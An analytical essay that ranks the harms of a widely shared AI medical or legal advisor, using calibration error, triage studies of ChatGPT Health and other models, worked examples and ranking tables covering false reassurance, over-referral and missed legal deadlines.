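Here n is the number of consultations about the affected type of case, e is the error rate in them, f is the chance that someone follows the wrong advice, u is the chance that nobody catches the mistake in time, and s is the severity of the harm. The count n should include every consultation until someone fixes the fault. A fault that lasts seven years, like the one in the QRISK2 calculator, therefore ranks far above an otherwise similar fault that lasts five days.

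Calibration matters because an advisor's stated confidence affects f and u. Suppose a model wrongly tells people that a lump is harmless. If its stated confidence is 95%, perhaps 80% of them follow the advice, and 90% of those never hear otherwise. If its stated confidence is 60%, those shares might be 50% and 40%. The harm falls by 72%, although the model is wrong just as often. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a model's answers when it expresses uncertainty. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous in the types of cases that a model most often gets wrong.

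*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured two of the five factors, error rate and severity. It tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians had rated the harm of taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. The best model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in about 9% of cases, and the worst model's in 22%. Scores on MedQA, a common test built from medical licensing exams, did not reliably predict a model's safety. These results cannot be used to rank faults by total harm, because each specialty contributed ten cases regardless of how many patients it sees, and nobody acted on the advice.

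### What sharing adds to the ranking

On one view, the number of consultations and the severity of harm are enough on their own to rank faults. One case type may come up ten thousand times as often as another, and the harm may range from a day's itching to death, while the chance that someone follows the advice varies much less. On this view, the fact that the advisor is shared doesn't help to choose between faults, because every fault in a shared model is shared, and correlation does not change the expected number of errors.

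The opposing view is that u can also vary enormously, and that sharing raises it more for some faults than for others. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a painkiller in 10% of 100,000 consultations and wrongly reassures half of 10,000 people who have an unusual sign of a blood clot. Both mistakes do equal harm, 60% of people would follow either piece of advice, and everyone asks a second advisor who is wrong 10% of the time. If that advisor's errors are independent of the model's, the dosing fault harms 600 people and the clot fault harms 300. If the second advisor instead misses half of the model's mistakes about clots because the unusual sign misleads them too, the clot fault harms 1,500 people, while the dosing fault still harms 600.

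Wu and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of second advisor matters. They had two more models review one model's recommendations and revise them to avoid harm. Their estimates imply that three models from three companies would score about ten points higher on a 100-point safety scale than one model reviewing its own work twice.

Sharing an advisor can also cause extra harm when many people are harmed at once. If K people are harmed together, and M is the number at which the extra harm equals the direct harm, the total harm is the direct harm multiplied by 1 + K/M. This factor is probably close to 1 for most medical advice, but it could be much larger for advice to sell an investment, or for a mistake that sends thousands of people to the same emergency department.

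A developer can sensibly shortlist faults by consultation count and severity, since it can estimate both without knowing how people respond to the advice. But people may catch one fault on that shortlist many times as often as another, and the developer could not tell this from count and severity alone.

### What expected calibration error hides

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin, she compares the average confidence with the share of answers that are right, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

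ECE = Σ (Nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where Nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. It does not mean that confidence matches accuracy in every case type.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two models each handle 20 equally common types of case and give 95% confidence for every answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
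| Accuracy in 19 case types | 91% | 95% |
| Accuracy in the 20th | 91% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| ECE | 4 points | 4 points |
| Largest gap in any case type | 4 points | 80 points |

Suppose 20,000 people ask, 1,000 with each of 20 case types, and each model gives 1,800 of them a wrong answer. Model A makes 90 mistakes on each case type, while Model B makes 850 of its mistakes on the 20th. If everyone asks twice, and chance alone decides which answers within a case type are wrong, Model A gives two wrong answers to about 160 people and Model B to about 770. Fewer of the people who ask Model B will notice that their two answers disagree and look further.

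Model B's failure therefore matters more, unless the 20th case type is much less serious than the others. Model B is also harder to correct by the usual method of adjusting all confidence scores by the same rule. Lowering every score from 95% to 91% would fix Model A completely. It would also bring Model B's ECE to zero, but leave its confidence 76 points too high in the 20th case type.

Users can't see this fault, because Model B's "95% sure" looks the same in every answer. It is accurate in 19 of 20 case types, so frequent users have good reason to trust it. Someone with the 20th type of problem may ask about it only once. To discover the fault, someone would have to collect many answers about that problem and know which were right.

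In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a model that was overconfident on one group of inputs, underconfident on another and well calibrated on a third. Its overall calibration looked almost perfect because the opposite errors cancelled. They then examined twelve language models on four real benchmarks and often found overconfidence on some kinds of question and underconfidence on others. The extent varied, and some models were off by a similar amount throughout a benchmark.

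### How well clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy

A model like Model B would be less worrying if doctors were no better at recognising their difficult cases. In one experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They were right 55.3% of the time on the easier cases and 5.8% of the time on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. So a patient with one of the harder conditions would probably have received a wrong diagnosis from a fairly confident doctor.

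Clinicians can also be confidently wrong about the same case. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants assessed seven cases. Accuracy ranged from 70% on the easiest case to 35% on the hardest, but average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. Participants were more confident about the hardest case (6.3) than about another case that 54% of them got right.

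Confidence is sometimes a better guide to accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of melanoma on the face, found a strong association between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy, but those who felt mildly or very confident were right only four to seven percentage points more often than participants overall.

Individual clinicians also differ in how sure they sound. For each of the seven dental cases, the standard deviation of participants' confidence was between 2.6 and 2.9 points on the ten-point scale, so two dentists assessing the same case might express very different levels of doubt. This helps a patient who sees both, because one dentist's hesitation may prompt another test, but she cannot rely on their confidence to decide whom to believe. Among the trainee doctors in *The relationship between time to diagnose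 and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in average confidence explained only about 3% of the differences in accuracy. In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims*, trainee family doctors and their supervisors were about 55% confident in their leading diagnosis but scored only 39% to 47% for it, and the more confident ones did not score significantly higher.

### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

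Boie and colleagues gave six commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 medical specialties, then asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 6.0 points, just ahead of GPT-5 at 6.3. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but more overconfident, with an ECE of 9.4 points.

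The differences between specialties were larger. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Some of the measured error is noise. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that was 90% sure of every answer would show an average ECE of about 2.4 points by chance, and more if its answers fell into several bins. The result for skin may therefore be nearly as good as the test could detect. But a specialty covers many case types, so a model could be well calibrated on skin questions overall and poorly calibrated on one kind of rash.

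A model's average confidence can hide overconfidence on one type of case. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, found an example in a model that had to decide whether written cases described probable Alzheimer's disease or memory problems caused by depression. The model was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. But its mistakes clustered in moderate cases of Alzheimer's with conflicting evidence, where it leaned towards depression with more confidence than its accuracy justified. It made fewer than ten mistakes in all, so the pattern needs confirming.

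*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared ten open models by specialty and type of question, measuring each model's uncertainty by how much its answers varied across repeated attempts. On questions about procedures and operations, the medical model OpenBioLLM was the most accurate but had the worst calibration. The most accurate model for a task may therefore be one whose mistakes are harder to recognise.

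A model's confidence scores can also match its accuracy on average without separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports little separation in 12 older models, whose confidence averaged 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones.

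*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 US licensing exam questions and 200 specialist questions with ten options each.

| Model | Right, licensing exam | AUROC | Right, specialist questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
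| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

Three of the models had informative confidence scores on the exam, but only Qwen's were still clearly informative on the specialist questions. The exam results for DeepSeek and Kimi are less certain than they look, because DeepSeek got only eight questions wrong and Kimi 18. All five models were right on the specialist questions far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, so lucky guesses cannot explain why confidence was such a poor guide to accuracy.

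This also undermines safeguards that depend on a model's uncertainty, such as systems that search the medical literature only when the model seems unsure. She and colleagues found that for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, searching every time raised accuracy on specialist questions from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the model's confidence did not usefully indicate when to search. Sampling five answers to the same question did not help much either, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

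None of these studies shows that doctors are better calibrated than models. GPT-5's ECE was measured on multiple-choice exams, which are easier to score and probably easier to answer than the written cases without options given to the internists, so it can't be compared with their overconfidence. Both doctors and models seem to be most overconfident where they are most often wrong. But doctors vary in how much doubt they express about the same case, while people who all ask one model will usually get both its mistake and its overconfidence.

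### Why so many users meet the same overconfidence

Language models are overconfident partly because of how developers test them. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Only one of the ten influential tests Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

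If a wrong answer cost L points, guessing would pay only when the chance of being right was above

t = L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of three points, the confidence threshold t is 75%, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 such scoring rules before asking them factual questions. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

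Developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which version to release, and competing developers use many of the same tests. Someone who switches to a rival model may therefore find the same tendency to guess. For example, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports that four open models had an average confidence of 91% to 99% on Spain's exam for entry to specialist training but were right only 62% to 76% of the time.

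Kalai and colleagues also tried having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers differed. This reduced the number of wrong answers, but it could make a concentrated fault harder to see. Suppose Model B does this, and its wrong answers always match. Its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 91% to about 96%. But in the 20th case type, its accuracy falls from 15% to 3%, because matching answers there are nearly always wrong.

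Changing what training rewards has a larger effect. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a model the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a right answer. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. Abstaining this often would prevent many confident mistakes but also withhold right answers from people who have nobody else to ask.

The advisor could instead keep answering but state a lower confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a training method that gave a medical image model high confidence on a dataset where it was right 81% of the time, moderate confidence where it was right 46% of the time, and low confidence where it was right 23% of the time. On the hardest dataset, its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Even so, giving low confidence on every answer to a difficult type of problem would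 be much better than what Model B does, because everyone with that type of problem would have a reason to seek help.

### Testing calibration where it is likely to fail

Researchers seldom look for these failures. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration at all. Multicalibration is a stricter standard than low average error. It requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. A simpler option is to report the ECE of the worst group, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does. With case types as the groups, the worst-group ECE would be 4 points for Model A and 80 for Model B.

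The number of test questions needed to detect a gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy depends mostly on the size of the gap. The table is for a model that is 95% sure of every answer about one case type. It shows how many questions give at least an 80% chance of detecting the gap and at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm.

| True accuracy when "95% sure" | Questions needed |
|---|---|
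| 15% | 3 |
| 85% | about 70 |
| 91% | about 300 |

Even with the stricter threshold needed for checking 1,000 case types, five questions per type, or 5,000 in total, would be enough to find a gap as large as Model B's. The questions within each type should describe different patients, because repeating one vignette tests only that vignette. Finding large, concentrated failures therefore takes relatively few questions, provided the tester has included the right case type.

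When nobody knows which case types to include, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method can be used to find some. It learns to group questions on which a model's confidence is off in a similar way, then averages the gap between confidence and correctness in each group. It still needs many questions with known answers, because one right or wrong answer reveals little about a model that is usually right.

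**Patient groups.** *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3 had an average expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. The questions were general, but a similar gap in medicine would leave people who ask in other languages with much less reliable warnings. To detect a difference between 95% accuracy in one group and 85% in another, a tester would need about 140 questions per group. She would usually need fewer if she took the same cases and reworded them the way members of each group might describe them. Using the same cases also prevents a misleading result if one group has harder medical problems.

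Testing ten groups within each of 1,000 case types would take 50,000 questions, even with only five questions per combination. The ranking rule can help allocate these questions by assigning larger samples to combinations that are common, serious and unlikely to receive a second check.

A model may recognise a disease in its textbook form and be just as confident when the signs are unusual. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. GPT-5 was 36 percentage points less accurate on the variants. The models were allowed to answer that they were unsure, but none did so on more than 10% of the variants, and some never did.

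Ordinary consultations supply few atypical cases. If 2% of patients with a disease have unusual symptoms, a tester would need about 3,500 patients to find 70 such cases, so writing them deliberately is more practical. She should then report the results for these cases separately, because they would barely affect the average in a random sample of patients and would count for 25 times their real share in a test where they made up half the cases.

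## Which referral failures matter most when the advisor is shared

An overconfident wrong diagnosis does less damage if the advisor still sends the patient to someone who can examine them, because that person may not make the same mistake. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 1,000 people, and doctors working without AI would correct 63% of those mistakes, the rough estimate given earlier. If the model refers everyone and they all go, doctors correct 630 mistakes. If it reassures everyone and only one in ten sees a doctor anyway, doctors correct 63, which leaves another 567 people with a wrong diagnosis.

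Many people consult a model before deciding whether to see a health care provider. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 41% of Americans who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before making that decision.

### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the Mount Sinai evaluation in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Some prompts mentioned obstacles to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport.

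Half of the 60 vignettes had a single right answer, and only four of those were emergencies. These four covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to them, the widely reported 52%. The team also ran a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies.

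| Emergency | Information given | Told to see a doctor within 24–48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With laboratory results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Supplementary test | 0 of 128 |

Across the first four rows, two responses to the same vignette have an error correlation of about 0.55. Someone who asked twice about the asthma attack would have had about a 76% chance of getting the wrong advice both times. If every emergency response had an independent 52% chance of being wrong, the chance of two wrong answers would be 27%.

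These counts also correct two claims from Digital Health's report. Its figure of 84% for a suffocating woman matches neither asthma vignette. It may be a misreading of another result, since asthma accounted for 84.8% of all missed emergencies. The tool failed 28 times out of 32 (88%) across both asthma vignettes. Reassurance from family or friends had a smaller effect than Digital Health suggested. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, and only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care.

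In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the study had not really tested the model 960 times, because most of the variations barely affected its answers. This is a serious objection to using the 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. But the same stability is evidence of a shared error, because the model usually gave the same wrong advice about asthma when the patient's race, sex or access to care changed.

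Ramaswamy and colleagues' data also confirm the over-triage figure. ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessary care in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (64.8%), though it mostly suggested a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. The rate was 95% when the tool had only symptoms and 34% when it also had test results, which most people at home don't have.

The tool's referrals to a suicide crisis line were even more uniform. The banner with the crisis line's number appeared in none of the 160 responses to 10 of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Two versions of one case described a patient who had thought about an overdose and was in equal danger in both. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 responses to the version that included normal laboratory results.

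### What later tests found

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argued that the tool is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving one recommendation from one message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of that argument in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they gave the study's 60 vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompts, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17% of responses. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. With the same reworded messages, the rate was 21% when they asked for a single-letter answer.

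Much of this difference may come from scoring. In every free-text answer that counted as a miss, the model advised the patient to be seen the same day. Many answers added that the patient should go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scale had no level for such advice, so the scorers had to treat it as an appointment within 24 to 48 hours.

In the asthma case with symptoms only, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, 2 of 12 single-letter answers and none of 12 free-text answers. A patient who switched from one company's model to another's would therefore probably have received similar advice. But a doctor who audited some of the answers disagreed with the answer key that this patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. One doctor's disagreement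 with the three who wrote the key is not enough to establish whether the six models share an error or the key is too strict.

Follow-up questions help only if models ask them and use the answers. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test, 37% of answers included a direct question. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models incomplete accounts of patients' problems and a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) compared models' triage at five points in conversations between nurses and patients. The models' performance did not improve with what patients said after describing their main complaint.

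Newer models may miss fewer emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With so few responses, ChatGPT's true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians judged that the model missed warning signs or a needed referral less often. This is the company's own evaluation, and a better average does not show whether the concentrated failures, like the one on asthma, remain.

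### Harm from advice that is missing

A missing referral is harder to catch than a wrong drug, which appears in the advice, where a pharmacist or the patient may question it. Wu and colleagues found that omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of severely harmful errors in their 100 specialist consultations. Not all of these omissions were missed referrals. The abstract gives the 76.6% as the share of all errors, but omissions were only 50.2% of harmful errors when mild and moderate ones are included. The choice of cases also explains part of the 76.6%, since 63.9% of severe errors would have been omissions if actions had been picked at random.

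Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary advisor that always reassured and recommended nothing. It risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, compared with 22% for the worst real model. A doctor had thought each of these cases worth sending to a specialist, so constant reassurance would risk severe harm less often among ordinary users. Models scored highest on safety when they showed moderate restraint about actions of uncertain benefit, rather than recommending as much as possible.

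Ten board-certified internists answered 30 of the cases without AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. This comparison slightly overstates the best model's advantage, because the researchers identified it from the results. The top five teams of three models scored 8.0 points higher than the top five single models. A patient might be safer on average with the best model than with a generalist, but still be worse off if they have one of the problems for which the model consistently omits a referral.

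### Whether people follow a correct referral

Users can choose the wrong level of care even when a model recommends the right one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they had a medical problem and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

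The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average when given the full scenarios directly. People who used the models were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the fourth group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

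According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. The participants were also acting out a scenario and might have taken more care with their own symptoms. But improving the model's medical knowledge will not by itself make people mention the symptom that matters.

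### Comparing these rates with human triage

Human triage is far from perfect. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses in a children's emergency department assigned the same urgency level as physicians for 53.1% of about 1,500 patients. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The study treated physicians' judgements as correct, so it does not measure how often physicians were wrong.

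The nurses' 53% and ChatGPT Health's 48% accuracy on emergencies aren't comparable, because the nurses saw real children at every level of urgency, while ChatGPT Health answered written questions about two emergencies that its testers had deliberately made difficult. If 95% of real emergencies resembled the textbook cases, which ChatGPT Health never missed, and 5% resembled the two difficult conditions, it would miss 2.6% of emergencies overall. The vignettes can show which kinds of patient a model fails, but estimating how many people it fails also requires knowing how often each kind asks for advice.

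### Ranking four failures

The rule for ranking calibration failures also works for referral failures. The table applies it to a million consultations by multiplying the values in each row. All the inputs are invented, because nobody has measured most of them, so the ranking is useful only to the extent that it stays the same when the inputs change.

| Failure | People at risk | Advice fails | User acts on the failure | Nobody catches it | Serious harm | People seriously harmed |
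|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance in an atypical emergency | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 1 in 10 | 36 |
| Only a blanket "see a professional" | 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 50 | 10 |
| Referral to a source that relies on the same model | 10,000 | 10% | 80% | 50% | 1 in 50 | 8 |
| Uniform over-referral | 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |

Falsely reassuring a patient in an atypical emergency matters most, because the patient loses both the right advice and the check that might have corrected the mistake, and has little time to recover from it. The advice may also sound confident. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots gave a high confidence rating with all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged. They gave a high rating 95.6% of the time overall, so ratings were not clearly higher for errors than for right answers,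 but a user could not have used them to tell the two apart.

One of the study's peer reviewers argued that people in true emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than to ask ChatGPT Health. That is probably right for crushing chest pain, but less convincing for atypical emergencies, because people who don't realise they are in danger have more reason to ask a chatbot first.

Reassurance would seriously harm fewer people than the blanket advice if there were fewer than about 280 atypical emergencies per million consultations, or if the model missed fewer than 14% of them. If it missed 8%, as ChatGPT-5.5 did on high-risk breathing questions, reassurance would seriously harm about six people and rank third. But that 8% is an average over all the high-risk questions, and the rate for atypical cases may be much higher. ChatGPT Health, for example, missed 88% of asthma attacks but no strokes.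 The order would also change if most patients noticed they were getting worse and went to hospital in time. If patients caught three quarters of the mistakes this way, reassurance and the blanket advice would each seriously harm ten people.

In the row for referral to a source that relies on the same model, 10,000 people have a problem that a doctor should see within weeks, such as a changing mole. The model refers all of them but suggests the wrong diagnosis to 1,000. The second source repeats half of these mistakes, as in the earlier example of a doctor who uses the same AI as the patient, and eight people suffer serious harm. If the source worked independently and repeated only 20% of the mistakes, three people would suffer serious harm.

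This failure would matter most if it also affected emergencies. Suppose the 10,000 people have urgent symptoms, and the model sends them to a telephone advice line whose staff consult the same model. If one uncaught mistake in ten causes serious harm, the total rises from 8 to 40. For urgent symptoms, a good referral therefore sends patients somewhere they will be examined, not just to another source of advice. For less urgent symptoms, the model could suggest that patients describe them to the doctor before mentioning its diagnosis.

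A shared model that handles a million consultations a day would cause 10,000 extra emergency department visits a day if it unnecessarily referred one more user in 100 and they all went. Doctors also refer people unnecessarily, but emergency departments have had years to plan for the usual number of these visits. An update to a shared model could raise that number everywhere overnight.

The effect depends on how full the departments are. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where patients arrive at random and one team treats them in turn,

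average stay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with capacity and arrivals in patients per day and the stay in days. A department that can treat 100 patients a day and receives 90 has an average stay of 2.4 hours. If the 10,000 visits are spread evenly over 5,000 such departments, each gets two more patients and the average stay rises to three hours. If they fall on a quarter as many departments, each gets eight more patients and the stay rises to 12 hours. With ten more patients each, arrivals match capacity and the queue keeps growing. Real departments can call in staff and treat the sickest patients first, so the formula exaggerates the danger to people with heart attacks. It does show why the last few unnecessary visits cost much more than the first few.

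The table assumes one serious harm for every 5,000 unnecessary visits, mostly to other patients who wait longer. Over-referral would rank first if crowding raised the rate above about one in 280. But extra visits show up in hospital records within days, whereas a missed emergency may never be connected to the model. If over-referral lasted a week and false reassurance lasted a year, the difference between the first and last rows would be about 50 times larger.

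Reducing one of these failures also tends to increase the other. Thomas Schenk, a doctor quoted by Healthcare Brew (2026), says models need to err on the side of caution because patients may leave out important details. Suppose the 1,000 atypical emergencies look just like 49,000 harmless cases. Sending all 50,000 people to hospital could prevent up to 36 serious harms but would add 49,000 unnecessary visits. That caution is worthwhile if the unnecessary visits cause one serious harm per 5,000, or about ten in total, but not if they cause one per 1,000, or 49 in total.

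A model may be able to reduce over-referral by gathering better information instead of raising its threshold for referral. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets the patient's words, but written telephone-triage protocols determine which questions to ask and what level of care to recommend. The over-triage rate was 2%, compared with 44% for a language model alone. A mistake in the protocol would still be repeated for everyone who gave the same answers, but an auditor could find the rule that caused it.

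Advice to seek care is useful only if people who need care receive it more often than people who don't. Suppose 1% of users need urgent care, and a selective model warns 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. About 15% of the people it warns need urgent care. If the model tells every user to "see a professional", that share falls to 1%, and someone who has safely ignored the warning many times has good reason to ignore it again.

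Hua and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many low-value warnings start to override them. In an example they give, a chatbot answered a user who felt dizzy with home remedies, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance and, at the very end, the questions it needed to ask. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* similarly warns that patients may ignore chatbots' disclaimers and treat themselves.

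The table assumes that habit leads 10% of people who need a doctor to ignore the blanket advice. This failure would do no harm if nobody ignored the advice, and as much harm as false reassurance if 36% did. Developers could measure this by giving some users the blanket advice and others a specific recommendation, then asking both groups later whether they had seen a doctor. Blanket advice also makes a model look safer than it is when tests check only whether the answer mentions professional help.

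### How legal deadlines change the order

The chance to correct a mistake usually declines gradually in medicine, but in law it can disappear in a day because many claims must be filed before a fixed deadline. Suppose an employee has three months to challenge a dismissal and, on a model's advice, first tries to settle informally. A lawyer who sees the employee in week eight can still file the claim. By week fourteen, even a strong claim may be lost unless a court extends the deadline.

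Legal deadlines make a blanket "see a lawyer" much more dangerous than its medical equivalent. If a model tells 10,000 people with valid claims to see a lawyer but never mentions the deadline, and 10% wait too long, 1,000 people lose their claims. If a model mentioned the deadline but wrongly told 5% of them that they had no case, at most 500 would lose their claims, half as many as with the advice that was correct but incomplete.

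Over-referral probably matters less in law than in medicine. An unnecessary consultation mostly costs the client money, although free advice centres could become as crowded as emergency departments. Relying on the same model may also be less of a problem, since a lawyer who thinks to check a deadline can look it up more easily than a doctor can confirm a diagnosis.

Omitted deadlines are also among the easier shared errors to test for. A developer can list common types of claim in each country and check whether the model gives the right time limit for each. Stating the deadline helps even people who cannot afford a lawyer, because some of them can file the claim themselves.
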